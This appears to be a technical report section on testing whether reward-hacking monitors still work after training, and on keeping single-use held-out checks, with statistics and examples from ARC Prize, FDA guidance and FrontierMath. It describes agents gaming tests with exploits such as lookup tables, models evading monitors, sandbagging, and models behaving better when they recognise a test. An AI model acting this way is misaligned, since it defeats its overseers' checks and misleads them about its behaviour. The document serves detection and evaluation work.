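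Monitorability can also fall without a known accident. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the model is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and could evade OpenAI's monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of that evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and the page doesn't attribute the decline to graded reasoning. A monitor that worked on one model therefore needs retesting on the next, even if the training logs show no problems.

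### Testing a monitor on known exploits

The direct way to find out whether a monitor works is to give it programs whose status the company already knows, because its ordinary readings can't show this. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) trained a model with a penalty from one of three monitors, all of which had passed the same accuracy test. For two of the monitors, the median suspicion score at the end was zero in all six runs, though exploits made up from 9% to 94% of the model's answers. Only running the programs on held-out tests distinguished these runs. The third monitor, a probe, read almost zero from the first recorded step while exploits rose to more than 95% of answers in every run. Zhou and Tao had validated it at one position in the model's output but read it at another during training. With only three runs per monitor,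 the study shows that a low reading can accompany few or many exploits, but not how often each happens.

*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) describes a useful test for image generators that judge their own output. The test uses 300 prompts, each paired with one output that satisfies it and one that violates it. The researchers built the set before training, never used it as a reward and scored it at every checkpoint. Because the examples stay the same, any change in their ranking must come from the judge.

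For the company, a fixed set has an important limitation. If the reserved monitor is a separate language model that nobody updates, it will give the same old programs much the same scores after training as before, apart from random variation. The fixed set then confirms only that the equipment works. What may have changed is the agent's style of cheating, and only the agent's new programs can reveal that. A fixed set is more informative for a probe on the agent's own activations, since training can change how the agent represents the same old program. The company therefore needs both old and fresh examples:

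1. Before training, collect several hundred programs with known labels, including exploits that the stricter test misses, such as lookup tables. Freeze the set, and record the monitor's mean suspicion, separation and detection rate.
2. After training, score the frozen set again in exactly the setting in which the monitor will operate, with the same prompt, the same access to reasoning and the same position for a probe.
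3. Collect new programs from the trained agent on development tasks, and label them with the stricter test, new inputs and human inspection. Measure the same three numbers on these.
4. Choose a new threshold using half of the fresh labelled programs, and measure detection on the other half.
5. Do the same for an agent trained without a monitor penalty, if the company can afford it, to see how much of the change comes from ordinary training.
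6. If the separation has fallen by more than chance would explain, stop treating a clean reading from this monitor as evidence.

The number of exploits limits how small a drop in the detection rate the test can reveal. Detecting a drop from 90% to 80% four times out of five takes about 200 exploits from before training and 200 from after. Detecting a drop from 90% to 45% equally reliably takes about 13 of each. If the agent cheats on 10% of tasks, finding 200 exploits means labelling about 2,000 programs. If it cheats on 0.5%, it means labelling about 40,000.

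The company could test the check by asking the agent to cheat or by writing exploits itself, but the resulting exploits may not resemble those that training produces. In an experiment on hallucination in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions*, a probe caught 68% of the cases in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning. Artificial failures can still provide a basic test. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) degraded samples of reasoning to confirm that their automated rater would notice. They present their measure as a complement to stress tests against models that try to evade monitoring.

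When few real cases remain, noise can make a working monitor look like it is failing. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) describes an evaluation of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly, in which monitorability appeared to drop late in a training run. The evaluation compares 30 answers to each problem with and without an incentive to sandbag, and the original analysis kept every problem on which the incentive seemed to have an effect. Late in the run, the model was hardly sandbagging, so many of the remaining problems had qualified by chance and contained no sandbagging for the monitor to detect. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the answers to decide whether a problem qualifies and the rest to measure monitorability. From about step 600, fewer than 10% of problems qualified, and they mark those results as too unreliable to report. Similarly, if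 the agent has produced only three exploits, the company should record that it can't tell whether its monitor works.

If the test shows real damage, the company may be able to repair it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues added a training stage that strengthens the statistical link between a model's reasoning and its output (*Monitorability Is Trainable*, 2026). This stage restored most or all of the lost monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less informative. If the company used this method, it would be training on something closely related to its reserved monitor, so it would need to repeat the test on newly labelled programs.

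The procedure also depends on a log of every signal that resembles the reserved monitor. For each run, the company should record which model graded the attempts, whether it read the program, the reasoning or the activations, how it defined cheating, and how many attempts it scored. The log should include any outputs from earlier models that went into the training data, since a model can inherit problems from them. Two graders with different names can be nearly the same signal, as the two versions of the weak judge were for Qwen3-8B. An automatic scan of the training settings, like the one OpenAI built, is more reliable than asking people to remember what they connected.

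### When to run the test

In the Qwen3-8B experiments, monitors that weakened generally did so gradually during training. A company that tests its monitor only at the end may therefore pay for a full run before discovering the problem, while testing several times during the run gives it a chance to stop early. But if the team chooses checkpoints or changes its methods in response to each result, it is selecting with the reserved monitor again, and the selected model will tend to look better on that monitor than it really is (the winner's curse).

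The company can reduce this problem by testing the monitor separately from using it to evaluate the agent. Someone outside the training team can measure the monitor's detection rate on labelled development programs at a few points fixed in advance. They tell the team only whether the rate is still above an agreed limit, not which exploits the monitor missed or how the agent scored. Nobody runs the monitor on the 500 hidden tasks until the end.

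The limit needs to allow for chance. If each of five tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a run with a healthy monitor has up to a 23% chance of at least one. Lowering the chance to 1% per test keeps the total below 5%, but the tests will miss some smaller declines.

The opposite error becomes more likely if the company abandons each run that fails and tries again. Suppose it requires the monitor to catch at least 40 of 50 known exploits, and the true detection rate is only 70%. About one such run in 13 will pass by luck, and the chance that at least one of ten independent runs passes is more than half. The company should therefore test the monitor once more on newly labelled programs before relying on it.

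## Keeping fresh checks for a single use

A working check gives independent evidence about a release only if its cases played no part in building the agent. The reusable holdouts described earlier let the company use one set of cases for many questions, but with a few hundred cases their margins of error are too wide to measure rare exploits. The company can instead keep a single-use check. It reads the result once, for one decision chosen in advance, and then stops counting the check as independent. This takes no special statistics, but it requires a supply of new cases and a plan for what to do if the agent fails.

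### The procedure

Suppose the company has finished patching its agent on the development tasks, and will release it if it exploits fewer than 1% of tasks. It would take these steps:

1. Write down the decision, the threshold and the analysis. For example, the company will release the agent if it finds no more than two exploits in 628 new tasks, and will otherwise hold it back. The plan also defines an exploit and says how to treat crashes and disputed programs.
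2. Fix the model, including its instructions, tools and settings. If the team changes any of these later, the result no longer describes the agent it releases.
3. Have someone outside the training team draw the cases at random from a sealed stock and run the check.
4. Read the result once and do what the plan says.
5. Log the use, with the version of the agent, the cases, the people who had access and the result, even if the company never publishes it.
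6. Move the cases to the development set, whether or not the agent passed.

Without a written plan, people can bias the result in good faith. If the check finds three exploits, someone will probably look again at those three programs and may decide that one is arguable, though nobody would have looked again if the count had been two. Psychology journals now encourage preregistration for similar reasons. Nakkiran and Błasiok cite a project that failed to replicate 62 of 97 positive findings from three prominent journals, and they consider analyses chosen after seeing the data a key contributor to such failures. The US Food and Drug Administration advises makers of software that marks possible abnormalities on medical images to decide how they will define correct answers, score the software and analyze the results before they collect test data. It also advises against adding cases to the test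 set because of how the software performs on them.

The company should retire the cases even if the agent passes them, because it will build the next version on an agent that it released because it passed them. The agent has also worked on the tasks, so they could enter its training data if the company trains on records of its work. Retired cases moved to the development set are still useful for finding the causes of exploits.

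### How many cases a rare exploit needs

If the agent exploits a share p of all tasks, the chance of finding no exploits in n independent tasks is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest exploit rate that a clean result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Finding no exploits in 300 fresh tasks puts the exploit rate below about 1%, and lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tasks with no exploits. The Hoeffding margin for 300 tasks is much wider, at nearly 8 percentage points, because it ignores how little a count varies when the rate is close to zero.

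If an engineer needs two hours to write and verify each task, 3,000 tasks take more than three years of full-time work. Those tasks can support one strong test or ten weaker ones. The table compares ways to use them. Each requires a clean result and keeps the total risk of passing a bad agent at about 5%. The last column assumes the agent cheats on one task in 2,000.

| Tests | Cases per test | Risk allowed per test | A clean result puts the rate below | Chance that the agent passes the first test |
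|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 5% | 0.10% | 22% |
| 2 | 1,500 | 2.5% | 0.25% | 47% |
| 5 | 600 | 1% | 0.76% | 74% |
| 10 | 300 | 0.5% | 1.75% | 86% |

If the company allowed a 5% risk of passing a bad agent in each of the ten small tests, a clean result would put the rate below 1%. But if it tested ten bad agents in turn, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one passed.

The last column shows the other drawback of a strict limit. An agent that cheats on one task in 2,000 cheats at half the rate the 0.1% limit allows, yet it fails the large test more than three times out of four. Allowing a few exploits in a larger sample reduces this problem. Finding at most two exploits in 628 tasks supports the same 1% limit as finding none in 299, but an agent that cheats on 0.2% of tasks passes the 628-task test 87% of the time and the 299-task test only 55% of the time.

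The cases also have to be independent. Running 300 tasks ten times each does not give 3,000 cases, because an agent that cheats on a task once will probably cheat on it again. If ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same task, m attempts at each of n tasks are worth roughly

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases. With ten attempts, 300 tasks and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 545 cases, so a clean result puts the rate below about 0.55%. The same problem arises if a program generates 3,000 tasks from a few dozen templates.

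### When the check labels cases wrongly

These sizes assume that the check labels every program correctly. If it catches only a share s of exploits and never flags an honest program, it measures s times the true rate, so the company has to divide its limit by s. A clean result on 300 tasks then puts the true rate below 1.25% if the check catches 80% of exploits, and below 2% if it catches half. To keep the 1% limit with a check that catches 80%, the company needs about 375 tasks.

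The company can only estimate s. If its check catches 45 of 50 known exploits, the estimate is 90%, but the true figure could be as low as about 80% at 95% confidence. Combining this limit with the one from the clean result gives a conclusion that holds with at least 90% confidence. A separate audit can supply the exploits for this estimate. If people reading programs by hand find 50 exploits and the stricter test had flagged 40 of them, the test seems to catch about 80%. This figure is too high if the readers tend to find the same kinds of exploit as the test does. The calculation leaves out any exploit that both miss, such as a well-disguised lookup table.

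False alarms matter more as the sample grows. If the check wrongly flags one honest program in 500, it will flag about six in 3,000, and an honest agent will almost never get a clean result. People therefore have to inspect the flagged programs, but correcting only those biases the count downward. The company should mix them with a random sample of unflagged programs and have inspectors judge them all without knowing which were flagged. Finding no missed exploits among 300 unflagged programs shows only that fewer than about 1% of unflagged programs contain one. A claim that the exploit rate is below 0.1% needs equally strong evidence about the check.

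Even carefully made checks can contain many errors. FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research institute Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set. Epoch AI kept the first version available so others can see what changed. The company should likewise keep its original labels available if it corrects them after a final check. It should apply each correction to every agent it has tested, and should not look for errors only in the cases its preferred agent failed.

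### After a failed final check

Suppose the check finds nine exploits in the 628 tasks, and the plan allowed two. Repairing the agent and testing it on 628 new tasks is still adaptive use of the check, even though no task appears twice, because the first failure prompted the repair.

One reason for concern is that each repeated test gives a bad agent another chance to pass by luck, so the risks add up, as with the false alarms described earlier. If each test wrongly passes a bad agent 5% of the time, the agent has about a 23% chance of passing at least one of five tests. If the risk in each test is 1%, that chance falls to about 5%. The company should therefore decide before the first test how many attempts it will allow, and divide its error allowance among them. To support a 1% limit on the exploit rate, each of five attempts with a 1% error risk needs about 459 clean tasks, compared with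 299 for a single attempt with a 5% error risk.

The company could also divide the 5% unequally, allowing 2.5% for the first attempt and halving the share for each later one. The total never exceeds 5%, however many attempts there are. The first test needs about 370 clean tasks, and each later test needs about 70 more than the one before. This suits a team that expects to pass on the first or second attempt. If a company used its whole 5% on the first test and failed, it can still run a second, but it should report the earlier failure and the larger total risk.

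The other concern is that a failure can show the team what to fix, as in the patching model described earlier. New tasks and a careful division of the error allowance don't help with that, because an agent that has switched to lookup tables passes every time.

The company can control how much the team learns from a failure. It could report only that the agent failed, name the category of exploit, or hand over the full transcripts of the agent's work. Suppose it wants to use the same 500 tasks for up to five attempts, stopping at the first clean result, and to keep the total risk of a wrong pass at 5%. If the team learns only that each agent failed, the guarantee has to cover just five possible agents, by the earlier argument for pass-or-fail answers. If the team also learns which of eight exploit categories each failure belongs to, the guarantee has to cover eight possible second agents,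 64 possible third agents, and 4,681 possible agents across all five attempts. The table gives the limit that a clean result supports in each case.

| What the team learns from a failure | A clean result on the same 500 tasks puts the rate below | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the agent failed | 0.9% | The team has to find the cause on development tasks and may repair the wrong thing |
| One of eight categories | 2.3% | The team may fix the named exploit and leave related ones |
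| The transcripts | No useful limit | Each new attempt needs 500 new tasks, and the team is likely to write narrow patches |

The company would also get 0.9% by using 500 new tasks for each attempt, with a 1% risk each time. So telling the team only that it failed uses up hardly any of the tasks' statistical value, and a company that is short of tasks could keep them. Replacing them is still safer if the company can, because a single remark from the person who ran the check could give the team more than one bit of information.

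A sensible default is to tell the team only that the agent failed and let the team look for the cause on the development tasks. If the team finds nothing there, the outsider can name the category of failure. When the failure is serious, such as deleting a customer's files or attacking another system, the company should share the transcripts, because understanding how it happened matters far more than preserving 500 held-out tasks. The company should then make its next final check a different kind of test, because the team has seen exactly what the old one detects.

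The plan should also specify what happens if the last permitted attempt fails. The company might start again with a different training method, or release the agent only for work where it can't tamper with the tests. If it simply adds a sixth attempt, the error allowance no longer holds.

### Where fresh checks can come from

New cases remove the effect of chance in the old sample, but they reveal the kinds of failure it missed only if they come from a different source. The table compares five sources.

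| Source | Cost | Blind spots it shares with the old check |
|---|---|---|
| More cases from the same generator | Low | All of them |
| Cases by a different team or method | High | Those that both methods have |
| Open-ended audits | Moderate | Those of the models that act as auditor and judge |
| Events after training | Low, but there are few of them | Depends on how people grade the answers |
| Outcomes in use | Slow, and any harm comes first | Fewest, but many failures go unnoticed |

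More cases from the same generator are enough if the company only wants to know whether the agent was lucky. If it wants to know whether it overlooked a kind of cheating, it should give another team the goal but not the old check. A team that has never seen the old check may well design one that catches lookup tables. A second check helps to the extent that it catches exploits the first one misses. If one check misses 20% of exploits and the other misses 30%, and their misses are independent, only 6% escape both. If the second check misses everything the first one does, 20% escape both.

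Open-ended audits such as Petri can find behaviour that nobody thought to list. They are less suited to supporting a claim such as "the rate is below 1%", because the auditor invents scenarios as it goes and the results don't come from a random sample of the agent's work. The company can use an audit to look for unknown problems and a fixed sample to measure the rate of known ones.

Testing a model on problems published after its training data ends is the simplest protection against it having seen the answers. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) opened on 21 March 2026, after the training data for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 ended. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026) reports that the model scored 96.7, compared with 69.3 for its predecessor, and treats the date as ruling out contamination. That seems reasonable for the main training data, although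 a developer should also check whether later stages of training used newer material. Each year's olympiad can be used only once, because it has just six problems and solutions appear online soon afterwards. Anthropic could also use programming contests and bug reports that appear after its training data ends.

Unsolved problems give stronger protection against leaks because nobody has the answers yet. The Open Problems collection in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* consists of problems whose solutions would be new mathematical results, and programs called verifiers check the solutions that models propose. Each solution effectively uses up a problem, so Epoch AI charges for access to the verifiers to help pay for more problems, and promises to grant access on uniform terms. A developer with access could presumably run many candidates through a verifier, so outsiders would need a record of its attempts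 to know how many it made before succeeding.

Outcomes in use are the closest to what the company cares about, but customers notice only some exploits. If 3,000 completed jobs bring no complaints, the company can conclude that the exploit rate is below 0.1% only if every exploit would have led to a complaint. If only one in 20 would have, the upper limit is 2%. The company can get a better estimate by having people closely inspect a random sample of finished jobs, with customers' permission. It also has to find exploits before they do much damage, so checks on outcomes in use should follow a limited release and cannot replace the check before release.

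### How institutions ration their test data

On Kaggle, according to a handbook from the publisher Packt, each competitor usually chooses two solutions before the contest closes, so the private test set is used to compare at most two per competitor. In at least one contest on DrivenData, another competition site, the entry with the best private score among all of a participant's submissions would count, according to a reply to kuddai in *Submission, which submission do you take as a final score*. Another participant concluded that submitting more was an advantage. Under DrivenData's rule, private scores are used to choose among all of a participant's entries, so the winner's curse applies and the private set is no longer a single-use check, although no competitor sees its scores during the contest.

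The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on abstract puzzles and games, keeps three sets of tasks, described in its testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*. Anyone may use the public set. The foundation tests leading commercial models on a semi-private set, which means sending the tasks to the companies that run the models. Those companies must agree not to keep the data, but the foundation accepts that some tasks may leak over time. A few trusted parties have access to the fully private set, which is used to decide the prize competition.

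The foundation's rules on use matter as much as its rules on secrecy. It tells developers that its evaluations are not a development tool and that they should not expect repeated rounds of feedback. It scores a single run, and it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year so that the main results come from tasks with less exposure. *ARC Prize 2025* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2025) describes a contest in which teams saw scores on the semi-private tasks while the contest was open. The foundation reported the private result once, after the contest closed, and teams had to publish their solutions before they saw it, so they had to finalize their models first.

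It also checks for overfitting by comparing scores across sets. It accepts a result from an outside submission only if the public and semi-private scores are within 10 points of each other on the first version of the benchmark, 3 on the second and 15 on the third. The allowed gap depends on how the difficulty of the two sets compares. The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that the second version has 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks. At a score of 50%, the standard error on a random sample of 120 tasks is about 4.6 points, so a 3-point rule could reject some honest entries by chance.

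Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. OpenAI has the problems and solutions for all but a set of 50, for which it would receive only the problems. Many of the mathematicians who wrote questions did not know about the arrangement, and Epoch AI's contract required OpenAI's permission before it could disclose the company's involvement. Without knowing the terms of access, readers could not have known which scores came from held-out problems.

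Holding out part of a benchmark makes it possible to test whether a developer's access to the rest raised its model's score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, the hardest set, along with their solutions, while Epoch AI held out the other 20. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems in at least one of two runs: five of the 20 held-out problems (25%) and three of the 28 that OpenAI had (11%). The sample is too small to support a firm conclusion, but there is no sign in these results that access to the solutions raised the score.

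The FDA's guidance is the most detailed and comes closest to the company's situation, because it addresses developers who retrain a product and want to release it again. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), which is nonbinding, covers software that marks possible abnormalities on medical images for a doctor. If the developer has trained the algorithm since the last test, the FDA encourages new, independent cases and discourages repeated use of the old ones. If only something else has changed, such as how the software displays its marks, the same images may be acceptable with new doctors who don't know the earlier results.

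Because medical images are hard to collect, the FDA will consider some reuse under these controls:

- The developer draws test cases at random from a larger database that grows over time.
- It retires images from outdated equipment and sets a small, fixed limit on how often it can use each case.
- Only the assessment team can see the data, and everyone else receives summary results.
- A log records who used the data, under what conditions and with what result.

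The log also has to show that the developer fixed each algorithm before testing it, and how often the developer tested other versions on the same cases, including tests whose results it never reported to the FDA. The guidance doesn't specify how small the limit on reuse should be.

A developer that reuses some cases should also report separate results for the reused and new ones. The company could easily copy this. Suppose its next test has 250 reused tasks and 250 new ones. If it finds five exploits among the reused tasks and 20 among the new ones, the gap is about three standard errors, a strong sign that its choices have favoured the old tasks. If it finds ten and 15, the gap is only about one standard error. A test of this size can therefore reveal severe but not mild overfitting, and the company should base its release decision on the new tasks alone.

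### What developers disclose

In the changelog of its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic describes correcting a result after benchmark answers had leaked. It updated its blacklist, reran the affected problems with the leaks removed, and found that 8 of 11 answers were still correct. All 11 had counted as correct before, so the rerun could only lower the score.

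Outside readers can question a system card's conclusions even when its test cases are new. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that some of the card's reassurance goes further than its evidence. Its author points to signs that the model can tell when it is being tested and to the use of very similar models to judge its alignment, but does not claim that the model is unsafe. More fresh cases would solve neither problem, because a model that behaves better whenever it recognises a test will do so however many new tasks it gets, and the judges will still have the same blind spots.

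For each evaluation it presents as held out, a developer could state whether any result from it guided training or model selection, how many versions of the model it tested, who held the test cases, and whether an earlier version failed. A developer that follows the procedure above already has these facts in its log and can publish them without revealing any test cases.
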